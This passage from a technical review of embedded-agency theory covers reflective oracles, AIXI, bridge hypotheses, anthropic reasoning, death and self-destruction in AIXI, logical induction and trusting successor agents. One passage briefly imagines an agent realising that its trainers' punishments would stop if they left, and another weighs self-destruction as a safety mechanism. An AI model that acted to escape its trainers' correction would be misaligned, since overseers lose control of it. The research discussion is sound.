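From the fourth round on, the agents always cooperate, because no further match can lower the weight on identical policies. But if $\alpha$ is 0.05, that weight never rises above 0.34 while they defect, so the agents defect forever even though they are identical. They eventually cooperate only if $\alpha$ is above $m_\infty/(1+m_\infty)$, where $m_\infty$ is the limit of $m_k$. Here $m_\infty$ is 0.1, so $\alpha$ must be above about 0.09.

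An agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment can behave exactly like an agent with a joint predictor. Meulemans and colleagues give the agent with separate beliefs a hypothesis with weight $\alpha$ in which the environment copies the agent's current action. Its calculations are then the same, but it wrongly believes that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate. A joint predictor can represent the similarity between the players without assuming this causal link.

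### Does simplicity favor cooperation?

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior should make $\alpha$ large, because describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different agents of similar complexity. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, a universe containing two copies of it may take little more than 1,000 bits to describe, instead of 2,000. They prove that, for any universal machine, encoding and oracle, the Solomonoff prior gives some pairs of policies and environments an arbitrarily high degree of functional similarity.

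But this theorem doesn't guarantee that $\alpha$ is large enough for cooperation. The hypothesis that the opponent is identical has to compete with simple policies that also fit the history, not just with other 1,000-bit programs. Suppose it takes 10 bits to specify that the other player is identical, but only 6 bits to specify a policy that always defects. As a rough estimate, $\alpha$ is then $2^{-10}$ and $m_\infty$ is at least $2^{-6}$, so identical agents defect forever. If the two lengths were swapped, the agents could eventually cooperate, provided no other persistent defectors had much weight. Which description is shorter depends on the universal machine.

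Real agents are also more likely to be similar than identical. Meulemans and colleagues give as examples organisms that share genes and AI systems built from the same base model. With the payoffs above, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if it raises the probability that the other agent cooperates by more than 50 percentage points, and weak similarity doesn't raise it that much.

### How far ahead the agents plan

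Planning ahead makes no difference in the example, because the agents care only about the current round. When later rewards matter, a $k$-step planner assumes it will choose the best action on each of the next $k$ turns, including the current one, and uses $\rho$ to predict its actions after that. Self-reflective AIXI uses this rule with $k = 1$. As $\rho$ learns to predict the agent's $k$-step plans, the later actions it predicts also reflect planning, which can extend the agent's effective horizon.

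This extension doesn't always lead to optimal planning. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition for their convergence theorem fails only in exotic cases. For every fixed $k$, Meulemans and colleagues construct a case in which a $k$-step planner with a Solomonoff prior never converges to the best response to its own forecasts, even though its hypothesis class contains the true universe. The class is standard, but the construction uses a specially chosen universal machine, so it doesn't show that failure is typical. Agents that steadily increase $k$ and reduce their approximation error avoid the problem.

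However, a longer horizon brings back the radioactive room problem. A robot with $k = 2$ keeps going in because it assumes that it will take the best action once it is inside, while a robot with $k = 1$ learns to stay out. In sink or swim, the same assumption is correct, so the agent with $k = 2$ jumps in, while the agent with $k = 1$ may stay on the island.

### Actions the agents never take

An agent can also mistakenly believe that another program is similar to it and never discover the error. Suppose the agent in the repeated game has $\alpha = 0.6$ and meets a program that always cooperates. Both cooperate in the first round, which makes the agent more confident that their policies are identical. It keeps cooperating and gets 2 per round, although it could get 3 by defecting. Since it never defects, it never observes that the program would cooperate anyway.

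In a game with known payoffs, such beliefs can mislead an agent only so far, because it won't accept less than it knows it can guarantee. This limit disappears when the agent must also learn the payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, any deterministic policies form a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, agents might do nothing forever because each fears the "hell" described earlier. An embedded agent can even treat its own departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

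Convergence to a subjective equilibrium therefore guarantees little about how well the agents do in unknown environments. Exploration could correct their beliefs, but nobody has yet adapted Thompson sampling to these agents and proved that they then reach an embedded equilibrium.

### What the list of requirements leaves out

In an appendix, Meulemans and colleagues list requirements for a theory of embedded universal intelligence. The classes of policies, environments and universes must be countable and contain all the computable ones. Combining a policy with an environment must produce a universe in the class of universes. If policies from the class control some of the agents in a shared environment, the remaining agents must face an environment that is also in the class of environments. The class of policies must include Bayesian agents that use a mixture over all the universes.

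A reflective oracle satisfies all these requirements. A reflective universal inductor does too, if we accept agents that only approximate optimal planning, though the approximation can be as close as we like. The list deliberately omits changes to an agent's policy, whether made by the agent or by its environment, so it doesn't address how an agent could improve itself safely while keeping its original goals.

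Meulemans and colleagues also want the hypothesis class to be no more uncomputable than necessary. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, but the existence theorem for the new oracle gives no comparable bound on its computability. As with reflective oracles, the agents must share one oracle, and how they could reach approximately consistent predictions without sharing one is an open problem.

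## Where the agent is in the world it models

A reflective oracle makes the predictor and its world equally powerful, but the predictor still receives its data as one stream of bits through a fixed channel. It scores each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the stream. A reflective hypothesis can simulate a laboratory where a computer runs the predictor's code $R$, and can use the oracle to find that computer's forecasts. But the mathematics does not identify this computer as the predictor itself.

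*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) describes the usual setup as two Turing machines, Alice (the agent) and Everett (the environment). Whatever one prints on its output tape appears on the other's input tape. In a more realistic model, Everett could read Alice's bit and then do anything, such as erase part of Alice's memory. Alice has no hypothesis in which this happens. A reflective oracle lets Everett contain machines as powerful as Alice, but the two still interact only through the tapes. Self-reflective AIXI also predicts its own actions, but its data still come as a sequence in which each position is fixed as either an action or a percept.

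### Bridge hypotheses

A theory of physics describes particles or fields, but an agent's data are bits, so the agent needs a rule linking physical states to its data to test the theory. Bensinger calls such a rule a bridge hypothesis if the agent treats it as uncertain and revises it as evidence comes in.

His example is a program called Cai, which sees four patches of color at a time, each cyan, yellow or magenta. Cai assumes that it is at the center of a small grid of white, black and gray tiles, and that each patch shows one neighboring tile. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. In one, each shade of tile always produces the same color, but the tiles change according to complicated laws. In the other, the laws are simple, but a gray tile to the north looks the same as a black one. The hypotheses predict different colors in the future, so Cai has to weigh complexity in the physics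 against complexity in the bridge.

Either extreme leads to absurd results. If the agent doesn't penalize complicated bridges, it could model the universe as a single apricot, with a separate bridge from the apricot's atoms to each experience. If bridges have to be trivially simple, the world will seem to consist of objects shaped like the agent's own sensations.

Designers could fix the bridge in advance, but they would have to be certain about the physics and about the agent's hardware, which may change. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger considers eliminating bridges. He argues that learning requires one process that supplies evidence and another that the evidence changes, so an agent has to link the two even if it knows that both are physical. The only possible exception he knows of is updateless decision theory, which has no hypotheses to update.

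Solomonoff induction has no separate category for bridges, but its hypotheses can contain them. Suppose a program simulates a world and prints what one camera in that world records. Its length is roughly

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{world}} + \ell_{\text{reader}}$$

where the reader is the part of the program that finds the camera in the simulation and turns its state into bits. Reflective hypotheses work the same way, except that the simulated world may contain machines that use the oracle. The prior penalises each extra bit equally, whether it describes the physics or the bridge. If Cai's first hypothesis takes 60 bits for the laws and 10 for the bridge, and the second takes 45 and 18, the second is 7 bits shorter and starts with 128 times the weight.

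Bensinger worries that designers might penalise one kind of complexity too much relative to the other. Solomonoff's prior sets the relative penalty by program length, but the lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, so the relative penalty is still partly arbitrary. The reader also specifies only where the data come from, not which physical process does the agent's reasoning. If two identical computers run $R$, the predictor can forecast what both will do, but only the reader identifies which computer's inputs the predictor is receiving.

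### Sleeping Beauty

The length of the description needed to specify a location matters most when several places in the world supply the same data. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When Beauty wakes, she can't tell which day it is. The problem is what probability she should then assign to heads.

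Under the self-sampling assumption, Beauty divides each world's prior probability equally among its wakings, so heads has a probability of 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption, she first multiplies each world's probability by its number of wakings, so heads has a probability of 1/3.

Suppose a reflective Solomonoff predictor is in Beauty's position, and a program needs $E$ bits to describe the experiment and one more for the coin. If the coin lands tails, the program needs another bit to specify the day, which it doesn't need for heads because there is only one waking. The three hypotheses (heads, tails on Monday, and tails on Tuesday) are then $E+1$, $E+2$ and $E+2$ bits long, so their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. This matches the self-sampling assumption. If the predictor learns that it is Monday, it rules out Tuesday, and the probability of heads rises to 2/3.

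If a world contains $N$ copies of the agent that are equally easy to specify, picking one out takes about $\log_2 N$ bits. Each copy then gets $1/N$ of the world's weight, so having more copies doesn't make the world more probable.

But these answers rely on assumptions about the code. Suppose it takes $a$ extra bits to specify the heads waking, $b$ for Monday after tails and $c$ for Tuesday. Then

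$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{2^{-a}}{2^{-a} + 2^{-b} + 2^{-c}}$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Probability of heads on waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The second row may be more realistic if Beauty has a lifetime of memories. The shortest program might then simulate the physical world and use a reader that follows her brain. The same reader would work equally well on Monday for heads and tails, but Tuesday would need a more complicated one because her memory was erased. Alternatively, the reader could search the simulated world for Beauty's current memories and print whatever comes next. This might treat the two days equally, but a search that stops at the first match would favor Monday again.

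In the earlier convergence theorems, a few bits of prior weight hardly matter because the data eventually outweigh them. Here the data can't outweigh them until something distinguishes the wakings, so the answer depends on the choice of universal machine. The predictor also gives more weight to locations that are easier to specify, which departs from the self-sampling assumption.

Amnesia is hard to represent in this framework, because a reflective agent always remembers its complete history. We have to treat the agent that wakes on Tuesday as a separate agent that starts with the edited memories. If the Monday agent maximises only its own reward, it then has no reason to care what happens to the Tuesday agent. One fix is to count the Tuesday agent's rewards as the Monday agent's too.

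### Bets and copies

With shared rewards, an agent that gives heads a probability of 1/2 can lose money for certain. Suppose a bookmaker offers two kinds of bet:

| Bet | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on Sunday | −14.8 | +15.1 |
| At each waking | +10.1 | −9.9 |

At each waking, reflective AIXI treats its actions at other wakings as fixed. The waking bet then has an expected value of 0.1, so the agent accepts it every time. Knowing this on Sunday, it also accepts the Sunday bet, which adds an expected 0.15. But together the bets lose 4.7 whether the coin lands heads ($-14.8 + 10.1 = -4.7$) or tails ($15.1 - 2 \times 9.9 = -4.7$). If the bookmaker offered the waking bets only to agents that had accepted the Sunday bet, the agent would foresee the loss and decline on Sunday.

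After tails, the agent's two wakings are in effect a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about its choice at the other waking can avoid the loss. If it is sure that it will choose the same way both times, it values the waking bet at $(10.1 - 19.8)/2 = -4.85$ and declines.

The choice of oracle can also affect where an agent thinks it is. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for pressing a button. If the original agent presses the button, it loses 10 points and creates 100 copies of itself, each with the same memories and facing a similar button. Each copy also gets 1 point for pressing its button, which has no other effect.

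If the oracle's replies imply that the original presses, the agent has to consider that it may be a copy. All 101 locations are equally easy to specify, so it has a 1/101 chance of being the original. Pressing is then worth about $1 - 10/101 = 0.9$, and it presses. If the replies imply that the original doesn't press, there are no copies, so the agent is sure it is the original. Pressing is then worth −9, and it refrains. Both sets of replies are therefore consistent with what the agent does.

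### The anvil dispute

Bensinger argues that AIXI can't understand its own death. It might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens, because its hypotheses predict what it will observe but not whether it will go on observing. He argues that adding programs that halt, or that print a special symbol for death, wouldn't help. Either instruction takes extra bits, and AIXI has never observed the symbol or the end of its own data, so a program that fits the past and keeps printing ordinary observations will always be shorter.

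One AIXI specialist replied anonymously that, for making decisions, death is the same as seeing blackness and receiving the worst reward forever. AIXI considers every computable pattern of this kind. It may not know that anvils are dangerous until it tries one, but that is true of any learner, including a child. If damage to the robot changes its actions in a computable way, AIXI can treat the change as part of its environment.

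Bensinger considers whether trainers could teach AIXI to avoid danger, for example by punishing it slightly whenever it approaches a cliff. AIXI might still jump to find out whether there is a large reward at the bottom. It might also notice that the punishments come from its trainers and would stop if they left. Even if it had a complete map of its own circuits, its planning formula would still assume that it will always remember everything and choose the best action.

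The argument about program length is less convincing. Suppose AIXI's best hypothesis simulates physics and reads from a camera. When an anvil crushes the simulated camera, the signal stops without any special instruction. A hypothesis in which AIXI keeps seeing the room would need extra code. AIXI can also learn what anvils do by dropping them on spare cameras and other robots.

But none of these experiments shows what reward AIXI would receive after its own destruction. A reader that turns a dead reward wire into 0 may be no shorter than one that turns it into 1, and both fit everything AIXI has observed. If the two readers have equal weight, AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 per turn after death and may prefer this to a life worth 0.3 per turn. In the discussion of *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger says a complete bridge should specify which physical states correspond to having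 no data at all. An agent has to get this right in advance because it can't learn from its own death.

A reflective oracle does not remove this problem. Reflective AIXI can predict exactly how a copy of itself will behave until an anvil falls on it, but what its own stream will contain after such an event still depends on the reader. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that radiation corrupts its actions, but it assumes its memory is intact. If the radiation changes the robot's memories, its next action will depend on a history different from the one in the agent's definition.

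### Lost probability as death

Ordinary AIXI does consider hypotheses in which it stops receiving percepts, because a semimeasure can give all possible next percepts a total probability below 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, since an agent that receives no percept never acts again. They prove that if value counts only the rewards received before death, death has the same value as a state that gives reward 0 forever.

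The agent's attitude to death then depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If the best available life gives a reward of 0.3 per turn, the agent avoids certain death. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers this to −0.7, but death still has value 0, so the agent seeks it. If death were impossible, the subtraction wouldn't affect any choice. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety mechanism, so that an agent destroys itself once it is capable enough to do so, but they note that a suicidal agent would be dangerous.

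Surviving also makes AIXI overconfident. Suppose every turn carries a 10% risk of death, and compare the true hypothesis with an otherwise identical one that has no risk. Each turn the agent survives multiplies the relative weight of the true hypothesis by 0.9, so after 20 turns that weight has fallen to about 12% of its starting value. Only the agent's death could count in favor of the true hypothesis, and the agent can't observe that. Martin and colleagues prove that, for computable environments, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to 0 on the path it follows, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that actions it avoids, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

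Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program can stop printing because it is stuck in an endless calculation, which has no obvious connection to the agent's death. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. A semimeasure then represents a set of probability measures, one for each way of distributing the missing probability among possible futures. A pessimistic agent judges each policy by the lowest expected utility that any of these measures gives it. If no reward can be below 0 and 0 is a possible reward, the result is the same as if death gave a reward of 0.

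The two interpretations differ in an example that they call the perilous environment. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the agent is paid. The reward on turn $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 is worth

$$2\left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{64} + \cdots\right) = \frac{2}{3}$$

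and the agent prefers action 1. But if it means ignorance, the worst possible future still pays 1 per turn, because 1 and 2 are the only rewards. Always choosing action 2 is then worth $4/3$, and the agent prefers it.

For a broad class of utility functions, a program can approximate the pessimistic value from below. This isn't always possible if the missing probability is interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

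A reflective oracle completes a hypothesis so that no probability is missing. In Wyeth and Hutter's terms, it picks one measure from the set, not necessarily the most pessimistic one. If a machine simulates the perilous environment and loops forever whenever the agent dies, the oracle has to replace those deaths with percepts. Always choosing action 2 then has value 2 if every replacement percept gives reward 2, and value 1.5 if every one gives reward 1. In either case, the agent prefers action 2 because the completed hypothesis no longer contains the danger.

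A reflective agent can still consider death if a hypothesis represents it explicitly. Martin and colleagues' proof uses a percept that has reward 0 and, once received, repeats forever. If we add this percept to the alphabet, the perilous environment becomes a proper measure in the reflective class, and an agent that knows it is in that environment chooses action 1. But an agent that is still learning can become overconfident, as ordinary AIXI does. Each time it survives action 2, the weight of the perilous hypothesis halves relative to that of an otherwise identical safe one, so after ten survivals the relative weight is about a thousandth of its starting value.

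### Two alternatives

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's space-time embedded intelligence (2012) gives up the fixed channel between agent and world. In its most extreme version, as *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes it, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The designers' task is roughly to find the best string of at most $l$ bits to put there:

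$$p^* = \arg\max_{|p| \leq l} \; \mathbb{E}_\rho[u \mid p]$$

Here $\rho$ represents the designers' beliefs about the universe, and $u$ measures how good the resulting history is. Death, memory damage and self-modification are just changes to the tape, so none of them needs special treatment.

But the formula doesn't explain how an agent should learn about its world. Soares objects that a theory of naturalized induction should explain how to form the beliefs contained in $\rho$, but the designers have to supply $\rho$. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* also questions whether a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

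In late 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published another approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose hypotheses jointly describe the physical world and the outputs of programs. A calculation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical facts would change if the program's output did. The agent can therefore look for its own program in the world instead of starting with a labeled stream of data, and its goals can refer to what the universe computes. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, covers how the approach applies to naturalized induction and bridge rules.

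The hypotheses are sets of probability measures, like the incomplete models in Kosoy's earlier work on forecasting. Kosoy argues that ordinary Bayesian hypotheses don't work here. If an agent is certain that a program for 2+2 outputs 4, it can't meaningfully ask what would change if the output were 5, so the bridge transform counts practically every program as running.

The agent plans for the worst case among the measures it considers possible, and it no longer has a single probability for each event. The theory also restricts the agent's goals so that running an additional program can never make an outcome worse. The agent can't, for example, prefer that the universe not run a simulation of someone suffering.

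## Agents with limited computation

Every reflective agent described so far gets its oracle's reply in one step, no matter how long the queried machine would take to run. Fallenstein and colleagues raised the main objection themselves at the end of their July 2015 talk, saying that the real world contains no reflective oracles and that real systems predicting other predictors will be uncertain about mathematical facts. For example, a chess player who has read every line of an opponent's program may still not know its next move, because working it out takes too long.

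Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, but this doesn't help agents with limited computation much, because the search for one is impractically slow and has no computable error bound. A trader who needs a forecast by noon would have to rely on a table of oracle answers that the search might discard a minute later. Two traders who stopped their searches at different times could also get different tables, which would make their forecasts about each other inconsistent.

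Scaling down both the predictor and its hypotheses also fails because, as with Soares's time-limited inductor, the predictor takes longer to run than any of its hypotheses is allowed to. A hypothesis about a world that contains the predictor would therefore have to predict the result of the predictor's computation without running it. A reflective oracle avoids this difficulty because it gives the action probabilities of a far more powerful machine as easily as those of a weaker one. It is not obvious that anything available to a real reasoner can play the same role.

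### What an oracle agent never has to decide

Wyeth points out that AIXI has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad. Suppose an agent can win or lose $1 by guessing whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd, and can first pay 10 cents for a calculator that displays the digit. AIXI computes the digit itself and doesn't buy the calculator. An agent without time to compute the digit expects to gain nothing by guessing and 90 cents by buying the calculator. To compare these options, it must assign a probability to a mathematical fact and estimate how much the computation is worth. Wyeth tried to include such choices in the theory by having a version of AIXI send a few bits of advice to a slower reasoner, but concluded that AIXI's computing power left little of interest to study.

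Demski and Garrabrant write that agents based on reflective oracles have "several major limitations", but name only one, unlimited processing power. It makes the agents logically omniscient, meaning that they know every consequence of their beliefs. Ordinary probability theory also assumes logical omniscience, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

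No computable probability distribution over mathematical statements is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. If an agent without logical omniscience starts with a computable prior over these statements and updates it on each new theorem, its prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant warn that its probabilities can then swing wildly as the theorems accumulate.

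### A reflective oracle with a time limit

Another approach keeps the oracle but lets it answer only about machines that run quickly. The forum post *resource limited reflective oracles* begins with a version that fails, in which the oracle must answer correctly about every machine whose running time is at most some polynomial in its input $n$. For any program $A$ that eventually halts, however slowly, a machine $E$ can simulate $A$ for $n$ steps and, if $A$ hasn't finished, query the oracle about $E$'s output on input $2^n$.

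Each run of $E$ is short relative to its input, so the oracle must answer correctly about all of them. The inputs grow quickly (for example, 10, then 1,024, then about $10^{308}$), so the chain soon covers $A$'s entire run. The oracle would therefore have to give the correct output of every program that halts, which no computable oracle can do.

The post solves this by forbidding a machine from passing on a larger $n$ than it received. A single limit $f(n)$ then applies to running times and query lengths throughout the chain. If a machine exceeds the limit, the oracle may give any reply. Only finitely many queries fit within the limit, so a program can find consistent replies to all of them.

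The post only sketches the proof that consistent replies exist, and a commenter asked for a rigorous one. The game construction described earlier seems to provide one. It requires a finite set of machines that query the oracle only about one another, and a machine that runs for at most $C$ steps can't write down a query longer than $C$ bits. But even with a limit of 20 steps and 20 bits, there may be about two million queries, which would require a game with about 86 million players.

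Such an oracle is computable but still very powerful. For example, it can determine whether any assignment of true and false to 100 variables satisfies a logical formula. A machine can choose an assignment at random and output 1 if it satisfies the formula. If at least one assignment does, the machine outputs 1 with probability at least $2^{-100}$, so a single query at threshold $2^{-101}$ gives the answer. Trying every assignment could take about $10^{30}$ attempts.

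The oracle also lets a machine trade memory for time. The machine does a few steps of a long calculation, then queries the oracle about another machine that continues from where the first stopped. According to the post, any problem solvable with $f(n)$ units of memory can be solved in time proportional to $f(n)$ with a suitable oracle, though one commenter found the proof unclear.

Machines within the limit can still query the oracle about themselves and one another, and the liar machine still gets a random reply. The post suggests this is probably enough for a reflective version of AIXI$tl$, a variant of AIXI that considers only programs of limited length and running time, but leaves the construction for later.

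Even then, a real computer has to find the oracle's replies by solving the game, which takes far longer than the limit allows. None of the agent's hypotheses can simulate the computer behind its own oracle, so the original mismatch between the predictor and its world returns at a smaller scale.

### Logical induction

Logical induction does not use an oracle. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain it using a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share.

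A slow process of deduction adds to a list of proven theorems every day. On day $n$, for example, the list might contain every theorem that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove in $n$ characters. A trader is a program that places orders each day based on the prices so far. We value its holdings in every world consistent with the theorems proven so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it.

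This condition has many consequences. One is that every price must converge. If the price of a share kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever, making 20 cents each time without risk.

*Logical Induction* gives an algorithm that satisfies the condition. The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one, limiting each trader's budget and giving later traders less weight. Each day, it searches for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing in any world.

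Such prices exist because a trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. For the statement "the price of this share today is below 50 cents", a trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at any other price would profit at every price. But a continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. A reflective oracle handles the liar machine similarly, with the reply probability in place of the price.

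A logical inductor can forecast the results of computations that it has no time to run. If a fast program lists machines that all halt, the probability that the inductor assigns on day $n$ to the $n$th machine halting approaches 1 as $n$ grows, even if the machines take far longer to run. If none of the machines halts but the axioms can't prove this, the probability it assigns on day $n$ to the $n$th machine halting within $f(n)$ steps still approaches 0, for any computable function $f$.

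The inductor also learns about its own probabilities. Suppose a fast program lists statements of the form "on day $n$, the probability of $\phi_n$ is between 0.6 and 0.7". The inductor learns to believe the true ones and disbelieve the false ones on the day they refer to, except when the probability of $\phi_n$ is extremely close to 0.6 or 0.7.

The inductor's probabilities for statements of the form "on day $n$, the probability of this statement is below 80%" converge to 80%. On any given day the probability is either below 80% or not, so someone with enough computing power can tell whether the statement is true. But the probability is so close to 80% that no efficient trader can profit from guessing whether it is below 80%. In the same situation, a reflective oracle sets the probability to exactly 80% and uses real randomness.

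These guarantees apply only in the long run. We could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor. There is no computable limit on how long a theorem's price takes to approach $1. If there were, a program could decide whether any given statement is provable by running two searches at once. One would look for a proof, and the other for a day on which the price was lower than the limit allows for a theorem. An unprovable statement's price converges to less than $1, so the second search would eventually succeed. No program can decide provability in general, so no such limit exists. Logical induction is computable at every stage, but, as with the search for a reflective oracle, its user can't tell when to trust an answer.

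### Logical induction with a bounded oracle

The forum post *bounded oracle induction* rebuilds logical induction with the time-limited oracle. Its market is a probability distribution over bit strings, each describing a possible world. To draw a string, the market usually picks a trader at random, gets from it a condition that the true string should satisfy, and then draws from its own distribution given that condition. This definition is circular, but the market can find its own probabilities by binary search with the oracle. The market ignores the condition if the trader takes too long or might exceed its budget.

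In this version, the trader and the market each spread $1 over the possible strings. If the trader puts $T(x)$ on the true string $x$ and the market puts $P(x)$ on it, the trader receives $T(x)/P(x)$ dollars. Suppose the market assigns probability 0.25 to a condition, and the trader spreads its $1 only over strings that satisfy the condition, in proportion to the market's amounts. The trader receives $4 if the condition holds and nothing otherwise, as if it had bought four shares at 25 cents each.

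The follow-up post *Oracle Induction Proofs* proves that no trader that runs within the time limit $f(t)$ on day $t$ can exploit this market. If $f(t)$ and the number of bits the market considers both grow in proportion to $t$, the oracle must cover machines whose running time grows as $t^5$. Finding the oracle's replies takes additional computation.

The new market has all the desirable properties of logical induction if an unproven conjecture is true. Most of the traders used in the original proofs never risk more than $1 on a single day, so they have counterparts in the new market. The conjecture is that the remaining traders can be adapted to meet this limit. The new algorithm isn't a practical improvement, because it needs an oracle and the original doesn't. But it shows how closely logical induction resembles reflective Solomonoff induction, which also draws a random program and uses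 it to predict future bits.

### From forecasts to decisions

*Logical Induction* acknowledges that its algorithm doesn't make decisions, not even about what to think about next. An agent could try to use the algorithm to choose actions by comparing the expected payoff conditional on each one. But long-run accuracy is little help with a single important decision, which might come early. The conditional forecasts can also be badly wrong. For example, the algorithm might early on give statement A a probability of 1% but give "A and B" a probability of 12%. The conditional probability of B given A would then be 1,200%, which the definition has to cap at 100%.

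Such errors may persist for actions the agent never takes. Shares in "the agent takes this action and gets a high payoff" then become worthless even if the action would have led to one, so traders have little to gain from correcting the ratio.

Agents that rely on proofs can make an even stranger mistake. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof of what each choice would give, and takes the $5 if it proves that the $5 gives more. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If the agent found a proof of $P$, it would take the $5. Both parts of $P$ would then be true, the second because an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. It therefore follows from the agent's axioms that if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true.

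By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if this statement is provable, then it is true" about some statement also proves the statement itself. So $P$ is provable, and an agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the $5. The reflective agents described earlier avoid this mistake because they simulate each action in a model of the world instead of reasoning from the assumption that they take it.

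An agent can avoid some of these problems by testing, infinitely many times, each efficiently computable hypothesis about what to do, and following those whose predicted rewards it actually receives. For example, it learns to value a bet on hard-to-predict digits of π at its average payoff. But if some mistakes are irreversible, testing a bad hypothesis even once could leave the agent unable to run any more tests.

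### Trusting a more capable successor

An agent that can improve itself or build another agent has to decide whether to trust a mind more capable than its own. It would have little need for a successor whose every action it could predict. Demski and Garrabrant use the term Vingean reflection for an agent's trust that its future self will pursue the same goals, even though the agent doesn't know exactly how. For example, someone about to visit a new city may plan the drive but not every step on foot.

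Agents with reflective oracles don't need this kind of trust, because they can query the oracle about the successor's code and find the exact probability of each action. A logically omniscient agent that knows its future self will act rationally can work out what that self will do.

Agents that rely on proofs run into Löb's theorem again. An agent that wants to accept whatever its successor proves from the same axioms needs to prove that any statement provable from those axioms is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this for every statement also proves every statement, including false ones. When Demski and Garrabrant wrote in 2019, the results that avoided this obstacle covered only limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome.

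Logical inductors come closer to being able to trust a successor. Garrabrant and colleagues describe them as placing "strong trust in their own reasoning process". An inductor based on Peano arithmetic also learns to trust stronger consistent theories up to a point. For any computable function $f$, it assigns a probability approaching 1, as step $n$ increases, to the claim that such a theory has no proof of a contradiction in $f(n)$ or fewer symbols. It never becomes certain that the theory has no contradiction at all, which lets it avoid the Löbian obstacle. But these results concern an inductor's trust in its own later beliefs and in fixed theories, whereas a successor may have a new design and different goals.

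### The procrastination paradox

Agents can also trust their successors too readily. Suppose an endless series of agents wants one of them to press a button, no matter when. Each agent reasons that a later one will press it, so none does. The forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that this can happen to agents with a reflective oracle.

Let machine $A_i$ output 1 if agent $i$ presses the button, and let $B_i$ output 1 if agent $i$ or a later agent does. Agent $i$ must press the button if there is any chance that no later agent will, and may otherwise do either. With the conventions used here, we can write this as

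$$A_i^O() = 1 - O(B_{i+1}, 1)$$

$B_i$ computes its output by checking whether agent $i$ presses the button and using the oracle to sample the output of $B_{i+1}$. Let $b_i$ be the probability that $B_i$ outputs 1. If $b_i$ were less than 1, $b_{i+1}$ would be too, because agent $i$'s choice can only add to the chance of a press. But agent $i$ would then have to press the button, which would make $b_i$ equal to 1. So $b_i = 1$ for every $i$, and no agent has to press the button. The oracle can consistently answer that the button will be pressed even if no agent ever presses it.

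None of the oracle's replies is false. Each $B_i$ outputs 1 because the oracle implies that $B_{i+1}$ outputs 1, and so on without end. But the outputs no longer depend on what any agent does. A machine that checked the agents one by one until it found one that pressed the button wouldn't help, because if nobody pressed it, the machine would never halt, and the oracle could complete its output to 1.

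A deadline solves the problem because the last agent has no successor to rely on, so it presses the button if nobody else has. Discounting also works. If pressing the button is worth 1 now and each turn of delay reduces its value by 10%, waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the first agent presses at once. Reflective AIXI discounts its rewards, so it wouldn't put off this task forever.

The discussion of the post includes doubt about whether a paradox that needs infinitely many turns matters. One reply is that people can immediately see that somebody has to press the button, and a theory of good reasoning should capture how they see it. Discounting also may not suit every goal. It implies that a flourishing civilization that lasts long enough and then dies out is almost as good as one that lasts forever, which not everyone will accept.

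### Which problem to solve first

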